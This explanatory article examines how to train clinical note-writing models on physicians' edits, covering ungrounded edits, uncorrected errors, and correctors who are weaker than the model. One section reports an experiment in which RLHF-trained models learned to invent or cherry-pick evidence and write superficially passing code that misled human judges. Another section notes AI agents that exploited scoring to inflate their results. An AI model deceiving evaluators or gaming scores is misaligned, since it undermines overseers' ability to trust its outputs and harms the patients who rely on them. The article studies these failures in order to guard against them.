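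The experiments used the tasks from the CIPHER study. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user. In the training data, a "strong" user edited for every hidden preference at once, while a "weak" user edited for only some of them each time. The table shows the average edit distance per word of draft when a strong user edited the trained model's drafts. Lower is better, because it means the user changed less.

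| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

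As the theory predicts, imitation gained almost nothing from the weak user's summaries. DPO did badly on summaries, partly because the trained model tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Adding imitation to DPO greatly improved its results on summaries. Neither combination was best in every test, but neither was more than about 0.16 behind the best method, and the pattern held when a different model acted as the user. The researchers did not run cost learning, so its bound remains untested.

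A busy physician resembles the weak user, except that the weak user picked preferences at random, so the edits covered all of them over thousands of drafts. A physician who never thinks about incidental scan findings omits them from her edits every time. For those findings γ is close to zero, and none of these methods can learn from corrections she doesn't write.

Choosing the model whose drafts get the fewest edits is also risky in a hospital, because that model's errors may be the hardest to see.

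### Edits that add what the model could not know

The simulated users in these experiments cared about style, and a model could learn their preferences from the documents. Clinicians also add facts, and Jeong and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on those additions.

The researchers started with 30,000 real visits from 2023 to 2026, across more than 50 specialties, and examined the assessment and plan in each note. Five of the six list Abridge as an affiliation, and the SALT team worked there too. They estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit. An automatic tagger flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers confirmed 80% of a sample of 20, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With only 20 notes in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be from 33% to 52%. It would be higher if the tagger missed some ungrounded edits.

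From these notes and earlier studies, they built a taxonomy that classifies each atomic edit by whether it changes clinical content or only presentation, whether the model's input supports a clinical change, and whether most clinicians would make the edit (global) or only some would, out of habit or local custom (personal). Clinical edits fall into five types: fixing a factual error, filling an omission, cutting inessential detail, making wording more specific, and adjusting certainty.

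| Edit | Content | Support in the model's input | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the physiotherapist's visit | Clinical | Grounded | Most clinicians |
| Changing furosemide to once daily | Clinical | Ungrounded | Most clinicians who knew of the change |
| "It's not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" | Clinical | Depends on what the patient and clinician said | Probably personal |
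| Turning a paragraph into bullet points | Presentation | Does not apply | Personal |

If a model learns from the furosemide edit that summaries include dose changes that aren't in the chart, it will have to invent a dose change for the next patient.

In related experiments on factual questions, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models are slow to learn training examples containing facts they don't already know. Their tendency to make things up rises in proportion to how many of these examples they learn. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that the damage can extend to facts the model already knew.

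Stopping training early may not avoid the harm, even though these examples take longer to learn. Jeong and colleagues stopped when the model best predicted a held-out set of edited texts, and their models still became less accurate. Presumably the held-out texts contained the same kinds of ungrounded edits.

### Training on raw and filtered edits

Real edited notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues made a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three small open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) drafted the section of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for the same stay, first in content and then in style.

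Next, a tagger, also built on GPT-5.5, split the changes into atomic edits and classified them. A filter reversed the unwanted edits by removing additions, restoring deletions and undoing replacements. Finally, each drafting model was trained to imitate either the raw or the filtered texts.

The table gives results for two of the models. Agreement is a score called MEDCON, from 0 to 1, for how well the medical terms in a summary match those in the clinician's own. Accuracy runs from 1 to 5 and measures whether the summary is faithful to the patient's earlier notes. (The filtered accuracy figures are conversions from a 0-to-1 scale.)

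| Training texts | Gemma, agreement | Gemma, accuracy | Qwen, agreement | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 2.32 | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.359 | 2.14 | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| Without ungrounded edits | 0.355 | 3.16 | 0.371 | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits increased all three models' agreement with clinicians but reduced their accuracy. A developer who measured only agreement would have chosen the raw edits. Filtering the edits kept more than nine tenths of the gain in agreement for Gemma and Qwen. It also left Gemma more accurate than before training and Qwen almost as accurate as before.

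The filter has to be thorough. When the researchers removed a random 75% of the ungrounded edits from Qwen's training texts, accuracy recovered only to 2.72. Removing the remaining quarter raised it to 3.32, and this last step accounted for more than two fifths of the whole recovery. Agreement hardly changed at any level of filtering, partly because the researchers had removed unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries they used for comparison, so ungrounded additions could earn little credit.

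Nurse practitioners checked summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the summaries from the model trained on unfiltered edits less well grounded than the untrained model's. When ungrounded edits were removed before training, the summaries were better in three cases, equal in six and worse in one. Ten cases is a small sample, but the results point in the same direction as the automatic scores.

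*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) is an earlier example of this kind of filtering. Two medical experts marked unsupported facts in 100 summaries doctors had written. Models trained on the summaries with those facts removed invented less and kept the key information. The marking took each expert 70 hours for these summaries and another 100 written by models, or about 21 minutes per summary, which is why an automatic tagger is appealing.

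The tagger is only moderately reliable. It agreed with clinicians on whether an edit was grounded in 75% to 80% of cases, depending on the drafting model. It agreed with them on whether an edit was clinical in 18 of 24 cases, and on whether an edit was global or personal in 13 of 25. Guessing would have done about as well on that last question, because the sample was split almost evenly between the two labels. The experts found the question hard, and were unanimous on only 64% of the edits.

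So it isn't surprising that removing "personal" edits as well had mixed results. It made Qwen and Llama somewhat more faithful to the notes but reduced their gains in agreement. The nurse practitioners rated the resulting summaries worse grounded than the untrained model's in four of ten cases, compared with one of ten when the filter removed only ungrounded edits. Dropping personal edits seems sound in principle, but this study doesn't show that a model can identify them.

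The simulated edits also differ from real ones. GPT-5.5 made about 23 atomic edits to each of Qwen's drafts and nearly tripled their average length, from 107 to 305 words. Real clinicians in the Irvine sample made fewer than four edits per note, although that team counted edits in larger units. Lighter editing would presumably have smaller effects, both good and bad.

The same model also simulated, classified and filtered the edits, which could inflate the results. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the classifying and filtering instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered to only 2.85. Some edits may have looked ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks notes that the clinicians could see.

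All three models also became less faithful to the notes after training on summaries that clinicians wrote from scratch, so editing is not the source of the problem. Experts put what they know into a document whether or not they start from a draft.

### Errors that nobody corrected

A physician has no finished summary to copy from, as the simulated editor did, and many errors survive her review.

In the earlier example, 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors, and physicians fix a third of them, about 17. The other 33 enter the training data in texts that a physician has approved. A filter that examines edits can't remove errors like these, or the omission of the nodule from the summary, because no one edited them.

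Training on these texts may still help, since 33 errors are fewer than 50. But some kinds of error survive correction more often than others. Suppose the original 50 errors are 25 wrong statements, of which physicians repair 60%, and 25 omissions, of which they repair 8%. The corrected texts then contain 10 wrong statements and 23 omissions. If the next model makes each kind of error exactly as often as its training texts contain it, it would make 10 wrong statements and 23 omissions in the same number of texts.

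| | Errors in the first 1,000 drafts | Repaired | Errors in the next 1,000 drafts | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 25 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Omissions | 25 | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 17 | 33 | 8 |

Repairs fall by more than half, but errors fall by only a third. The share of errors that are omissions rises from half to 70%, and physicians catch 24% of all errors, down from 34%, although they are as careful as before. Anyone who judges the improvement by the edit log will overestimate it. After several rounds, the model would make few errors that physicians notice and nearly as many omissions as at the start.

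Researchers raised a similar concern about clinical prediction models before language models were writing notes. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that clinicians who act on a model's imperfect predictions change the data that later models learn from. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) warned that updating a model already in use can amplify its errors unless developers work to prevent it.

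The training method affects how much harm an uncorrected error does. A model trained by imitation learns to repeat the error. SALT reinforces every word the clinician left unchanged, so it explicitly teaches the model to repeat an uncorrected wrong statement.

Preference learning is safer here. An error that appears in both the draft and the final text largely cancels out of the comparison, and an unedited draft has no effect because y and y′ are identical. But this also means the developer learns nothing from the many drafts that physicians rightly left unchanged.

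Cost learning, which trains a model to minimise users' edits, may be the riskiest method. An error that nobody notices adds nothing to the edit count, while an accurate sentence that a physician rewords for style adds several words. The training can therefore favour plausible errors over accurate but clumsy sentences. CIPHER has a milder version of the same fault, because it stores a description as confirmed whenever the user makes few edits.

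### A training procedure

Together these results suggest a procedure for hospitals and developers, though nobody has yet tested all of it on real edits.

1. Keep the exact input behind each draft, as an audit also requires. Without it, nobody can tell later whether an edit was grounded.

2. Split each edited draft into atomic edits, so that a useful change and a harmful one in the same sentence can have different fates. A language model can do most of this, with a person checking a sample. Where clinicians are willing to pick a reason from a short list, their answers will be better than the model's guess.

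3. Leave out edits that the input doesn't support, and personal ones. Ungrounded edits are still worth counting, because they show what information the model lacks. If physicians keep correcting doses they changed at the bedside, the hospital should find a way to get those changes into the chart sooner. For personal edits, it is probably safer to count how many clinicians independently make the same kind of change than to ask a model for its opinion. Edits that only one clinician makes can go into a written description for that clinician's own drafts. The filtered text is a training example and not a correct document, since it puts the old furosemide dose back, so nobody should use it as an answer key or return it to the patient's record.

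4. Weight what remains by the corrector's measured reliability. Suppose a second reviewer finds that a share p of a clinician's edits are right. A weight of 2p − 1 gives 0.8 to someone who is right 90% of the time and zero to someone who is right half the time. Text that the clinician left alone needs a separate weight, which depends on the catch rate. If 5% of drafts contain an error, about one signed text in 100 is still wrong when the clinician catches 80% of errors, and about one in 30 when the clinician catches a third. Audits measure one person's catch rate only roughly, so it is better to set these weights for groups than for individuals.

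5. Test the trained model on reports that experts wrote without a draft. Edited texts favour the model that wrote the drafts. *StalePO* (2026) compared 24,220 English–Hindi translations that people had corrected with the old system's drafts and with a newer model's translations. The corrected text was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and closer to the newer model's version in 23.7%. When the corrected texts served as the answer key, better translations got worse scores. Reports written from scratch have their own faults, so a reviewer should first remove facts that the model couldn't have known. The test also needs a separate score for accuracy against the input, because agreement alone would have favoured the raw edits in Jeong and colleagues' study. For omissions, the reviewer can list from the chart what each summary must contain, such as a nodule that needs another scan, and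 count how many of those items the model includes.

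## Correcting a model that outperforms its corrector

Developers release better models every few months, while the skill of the physician who corrects the drafts stays about the same. Once the drafts are better than what she would write herself, her edits may add more errors than they remove. Training on those edits could then make the model worse.

### When editing lowers the error rate

Suppose a share e of the items in a set of drafts is wrong, where an item is anything that can be right or wrong, such as a dose or a diagnosis. The corrector repairs wrong items at her catch rate, c, and makes right items wrong at her spoil rate, b. After editing, the share of wrong items is

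e(1 − c) + (1 − e)b

This is lower than e only when

e > b / (b + c)

A catch rate of 0.33 matches the physicians who edited flawed replies to patients in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. If the spoil rate is 0.03, which is a guess, the threshold is 0.03 / 0.36, or about 8%. When 20% of items are wrong, editing removes 6.6 percentage points of error and adds 2.4, so the error rate falls by 4.2 points. When 5% are wrong, editing removes 1.65 points and adds 2.85, so the error rate rises by 1.2. The physician is equally careful in both cases. (Models that correct drafts face the same trade-off.)

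A corrector can be worse than the model and still improve its drafts if she changes only what she feels sure about. Suppose she is wrong 15% of the time. If she replaced every item with her own answer, she would help only when the model was wrong more than 15% of the time. By changing only what she feels sure about, she might repair 30% of the wrong items and spoil 1% of the right ones, in which case she would help whenever the model was wrong more than about 3% of the time.

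The formula counts all errors equally. If an average error she repairs matters k times as much as one she introduces, the threshold becomes b / (b + kc). With k = 5 and the original rates, the threshold falls from 8% to under 2%. A physician who fixes doses and occasionally muddles a minor diagnosis may therefore be worth keeping as the corrector well after she starts introducing more errors than she repairs.

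A hospital can apply the test without knowing e, c or b. Editing lowers the error rate exactly when repairs outnumber new errors, so a second reviewer only has to judge a sample of the items the physician changed. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap as wide as 60 repairs to 40 new errors in 100 changes.

In several experiments with good models, people who overrode the model introduced more errors than they fixed. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of the oesophagus for early signs of cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. They rejected a wrong suggestion and reached the right diagnosis in only about 5%.

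The results are similar in lie detection. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were right 76% of the time. Copying the model would have made them right 89% of the time, so they must have overturned at least about 15% of its correct predictions. The paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people and AI tends to help on tasks where people outperform the AI and to hurt where the AI is better.

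*EduPanel* (2026) reports measured proxies for both rates, though in education. Experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some into which the researchers had deliberately put errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. If every disagreement had led to an edit, and every edit of a planted error had fixed it, the threshold would be 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.44), or about 19%. In practice, the experts often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the instances where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right.

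### Physicians who oversaw an AI's consultations

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians improve a strong system's drafts. The system, g-AMIE, is a Google research model that interviews patients by text chat but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or advice. After the interview, it writes a note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

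Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, going through each one with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same restrictions as g-AMIE and wrote the same kinds of documents. A more experienced physician, who didn't know who had done the interview, then edited the documents and decided whether the message to the patient could be sent. Independent physicians rated the original and edited versions.

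| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis correct, as graded by a model | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Overseeing physician accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Edits worsened the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's drafts in 13 of 60 scenarios (21.7%), improved it in four and made no difference in 43. If edits were equally likely to help and to hurt, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about one time in twenty, so the edits were probably harmful on balance. Edits to the clinicians' drafts tended to improve the diagnoses, doing so in 12 scenarios for one group and ten for the other.

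The threshold predicts this pattern, since the clinicians' drafts contained more errors to repair. Vedadi and colleagues point out that it could also be regression towards the mean. A very good draft has more room to get worse than better, even if the editor changes it at random.

The results for management plans were more mixed. Edits generally worsened g-AMIE's choice of tests, where it had done best, and improved its follow-up recommendations. Editing improved the completeness of the clinicians' notes more than that of g-AMIE's, and did not clearly improve accuracy or readability.

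The overseeing physicians thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed an edit of likely clinical importance. But independent raters judged that the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases. Disagreement about style may explain some of this. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater could easily mark a note down for lacking them. The physicians also consistently removed statements that g-AMIE had made up, a benefit that ratings of diagnostic quality may not reflect.

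Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a whole consultation by text. This figure is approximate because the consultation times come from an earlier study. Most of the saving presumably comes from the system doing the interview. Editing was demanding, and physicians spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's drafts than on the clinicians' shorter ones.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a contest between AI and clinicians. Physicians rarely interview patients by text or hold back their diagnosis, and nobody had trained the overseers for this kind of editing. The overseers also couldn't ask the patient questions themselves. They might have made better changes if they had practiced and been able to call the patient.

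The trial's design also removed the signing expert's main advantage, which is having information about the patient that the model lacks. All the facts about the patient were in the actor's script, and the overseeing physician had only the transcript, so no edit could resemble the change to the furosemide dose in the invented discharge summary. The trial is therefore good evidence about how physicians second-guess a strong model's diagnosis from the same information, but poor evidence about editing by the physician who treated the patient.

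### Notes that clinicians write better

A 2026 comparison by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, had the opposite result. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the researchers gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten aspects of quality without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases.

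The gap was widest for a patient with acute back pain, at 43.8 points out of 50 against 20.3. HealthDay (2026) reports that, across all the cases, the tools trailed most on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of five, followed by organisation and usefulness. If the gaps on the other aspects were no larger than these and the cases counted equally, the average gap in the other four cases was at most about seven points, which is still a clear deficit but much smaller than the 23.5 points for back pain.

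The recordings were harder than a text chat. Federal Practitioner reports that one had background noise, one had a masked speaker and two had non-English accents, and that the gaps were wider with noise and masks. But the clinicians were writing for a study, without the pressure of a real clinic. The study pooled 11 products and could not report on them individually, so the best tool may have been much better than the average. It also didn't test notes that clinicians had edited.

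The clinicians worked from the same recordings as the tools, so their advantage here came from listening and writing. In a real visit, they would also know things that nobody had said aloud. Nursing researcher Maxim Topaz told Federal Practitioner that findings a clinician notices during an examination but doesn't narrate are systematically underrepresented in AI notes. For such facts, e can be close to 100%, because the model has no way to get them right. An edit like the furosemide change therefore improves the draft no matter how good the model is.

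### Judging strength item by item

Within the same document, a physician can judge a dose better than the model and a rare diagnosis worse, so it makes little sense to ask whether physicians in general are stronger or weaker than models.

A study of AMIE, a less restricted relative of g-AMIE, shows such a split with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 people before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Independent physicians, who didn't know which work was AMIE's, found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of their lists of possible diagnoses or the safety of their plans. But the staff's plans were more practical and more cost-effective. A developer could reasonably learn from the staff's edits to a plan while being wary of their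 edits to a diagnosis.

An expert's chance of improving on the model also depends on whether the item is a single mark or a total. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings with AI support typically did no better than the AI alone on individual awakenings. But when they used the AI to check their work, they often beat it on clinically important counts, perhaps because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total.

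An expert's rank is a poor substitute for measuring how often they are right when they overrule a model. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* examined cases in which clinicians disagreed with an AI's diagnosis and rejected its advice. Professors were right in 11 of 26 such cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. The juniors should probably have deferred more often, but the professors did no better than the senior residents. In the endoscopy study, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with.

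The table applies the threshold to three kinds of item in a discharge summary. All the rates are invented.

| Item | Wrong in drafts (e) | Catch rate (c) | Spoil rate (b) | Threshold | Wrong after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 10% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Diagnoses | 5% | 0.33 | 0.03 | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Findings that need follow-up | 10% | 0.08 | 0.005 | 5.9% | 9.7% |

Given these figures, the physician should correct doses freely. Her changes to diagnoses do slight harm on average, so it would be worth asking her for a reason, or a colleague for a second opinion, before a change goes into the training data. She must still be able to make the change in the patient's record, because she is responsible for it. For findings such as the lung nodule, her editing passes the test but achieves almost nothing, and the hospital needs another way to find them.

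Anyone who uses the formula has to measure all three rates on the same unit. If a summary contains 60 statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 45% of summaries contain at least one error. Comparing that 45% with a threshold of 8% would suggest that editing is well worthwhile, but if the 8% was calculated from single statements, the figure to compare is 1%, which is below the threshold. A spoil rate of 3% per statement would mean that the physician spoils nearly two statements per summary on average. A careful editor who leaves most of the text alone should spoil far fewer.

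A model's confidence can help identify the items where a person is useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers set aside 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model had got 62% of them wrong, so even a mediocre corrector should help. But seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model had got right and by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. On questions like these, it may be better to ask the person without showing the model's answers.

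### Wrong answers that people find convincing

The catch rate may change as a model improves. If developers train a model to win people's approval, it may learn to produce errors that people don't notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model to get high scores from a reward model, which imitates people's judgements. The researchers applied it to small models in two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

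| Task | Rise in approval after training | People's error rate before | People's error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers barely became more accurate. In the first row's experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. With a spoil rate of 0.03, that drop would raise the threshold for useful editing from about 5% to about 8%. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run but failed harder ones.

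In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the experiment. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story. Since the model being trained could not work out the right answer and would have gained nothing by giving it, it could only learn to sound persuasive.

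Researchers repeated the general-preference version with a newer model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

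The original team replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because people short of time can't check a long text either. This isn't a very convincing defence of the size of the effect, since a developer would normally let a model read the document it has to answer questions about. But it describes some physicians rather well. A physician who signs a summary without opening the chart is rewarding the text for sounding right, just as the reward model did. Together, the two studies suggest that the danger comes mostly from approval by people who haven't looked at the source. A developer can reduce it by training only on judgements from reviewers who have looked at it.

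### Training a strong model on weak labels

If a corrector's edits are unreliable, a developer can still treat them as noisy evidence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) distinguishes scalable oversight, which helps the supervisor judge better, from weak-to-strong training, which aims to produce a better model from her labels despite her mistakes.

Burns and colleagues introduced the weak-to-strong approach in 2023, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. The larger model often ends up more accurate than its teacher. *DC-W2S* (2026), which applies the idea to reasoning in biology, attributes this to the stronger model's better internal representations of the subject. Roughly speaking, the labels show the model which parts of its existing knowledge the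 task needs, and scattered mistakes don't fit any pattern it could learn.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered. If w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and t is its accuracy when trained on correct labels, then

gap recovered = (s − w) / (t − w)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% when trained on correct labels, a student that scores 70% when trained on the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap. A negative figure means the student did worse than its teacher.

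Results vary widely between tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a standard method with GPT-2 as the teacher recovered 61% of the gap on science questions, 27% on a test of everyday reasoning and −11% on yes-or-no questions. The paper's own method trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, and uses the weak labels only for the rest. This raised the three figures to 65%, 35% and 15%. A clinical version would learn from physicians' edits only where the model is not reliably right, which again requires knowing the error rate for each kind of item.

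In 2026 AI agents did much better on one of these tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning known methods for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude then recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and sometimes exploited this to inflate their results. One of the agents' two best ideas also worked for mathematics and programming, but the other failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a full-sized commercial model, the score rose half a point, which is within the noise.

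Some evidence also suggests that weak models can sometimes replace people as a source of labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Tao and Li in which a weak model's preferences in some cases trained a stronger model as well as human preferences did, or better. This could lower the cost of labeling, but preferences about chatbot replies are very different from facts about a patient.

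None of these experiments used experts' edits to documents, so applying their results to such edits is a large extrapolation. Physicians' mistakes often follow a pattern. If nearly all physicians leave incidental scan findings out of discharge summaries, a strong model trained on their edits can easily learn to do the same, and may then omit findings it would otherwise have included. Weak-to-strong training is therefore more promising when correctors' errors are isolated slips than when most correctors make the same error.

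### Critiques and checkable claims

A strong model can also help the physician find its faults. A critique might read, "The scan report recommends a repeat scan in three months, and the summary does not mention it." She might never have noticed the omission herself, but she can confirm it in seconds by opening the report. A good critique helps her catch more faults even if she is not better than the model.

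The evidence for critiques is suggestive. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a customised GPT-4 compared its own diagnosis with the physician's and wrote critiques of both. Physicians who used it did better than those with conventional resources, but the trial can't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the model's answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained a strong model to write critiques for a weak one, as one of several methods they tuned by hand. None of these hand-tuned methods recovered more than 23% of the gap on the chatbot task. A physician may benefit more from critiques than their weak model did, because she can look things up.

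A model's critique helps the corrector only if she can check it independently. If she can't assess the stated reasons why a diagnosis is unlikely, she has to trust the model, and a wrong critique could lead her to make a correct item wrong.

Splitting a document into separate claims makes more of it checkable. The sentence "He improved on intravenous diuretics and is going home on furosemide 40 mg twice daily" makes at least four claims, which are that he received intravenous diuretics, that he improved, that he is going home on furosemide, and that the dose is 40 mg twice a day. A nurse or a scribe could check most of these against the chart. Judgements are harder to split. Whether heart failure explains all of the patient's breathlessness depends on all the findings considered together, so checking each fact separately won't settle it.

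How the software presents each claim also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts when a model was unsure of its verdict. Showing only the evidence the model had found, without the verdict, raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. No other format achieved both results, and the formats that helped most when the model was right also misled people most when it was wrong.

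This seems to conflict with the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, in which linked sources made some physicians drop a correct answer. But those physicians had seen the model's answer along with its sources. For a discharge summary, the software could show the chart entry beside each claim and leave out any label such as "supported". The claim would still reveal what the model concluded, so some of its influence would remain.

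Checking the claims in a draft can't reveal what the draft omits, so someone still has to decide which findings in the chart the summary must contain. When a strong model writes the draft, this may be the most useful judgement a physician can contribute.

### Checking against later outcomes

When a physician and a strong model disagree, a third opinion may be no better than the first two. Sometimes the hospital can instead store both the draft's version and the physician's, then check later which one was right. Counting the results shows how many errors the physician fixed and how many they introduced, without needing an expert to judge.

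Brodeur and colleagues used this method to score AMIE. Eight weeks after each appointment, they took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. However, the clinic's staff had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it may have influenced the diagnosis they wrote in the chart.

The problem also affects much larger datasets. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. As the review notes, the clinicians had access to the list, so the figure measures agreement and not accuracy. A useful outcome has to come from something the draft couldn't influence, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

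Independent outcomes are easier to get when a second check is already routine. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes a hospital that revised emergency doctors' readings of children's X-rays the next day when necessary. On days without AI support, 35 of 405 readings (8.6%) needed revision, compared with 15 of 262 (5.7%) on days with it. The difference could be due to chance. The hospital would need about 1,200 examinations in each group to be likely to confirm a difference of that size.

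Individual physicians may not learn much from outcomes on their own. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a drug. The physicians saw how each patient responded, which was enough to reveal the error, but they struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. A hospital therefore can't rely on experience to teach its staff when to overrule a model. It would do better to keep a running count of how often the draft or the edit proved right for each kind of item.
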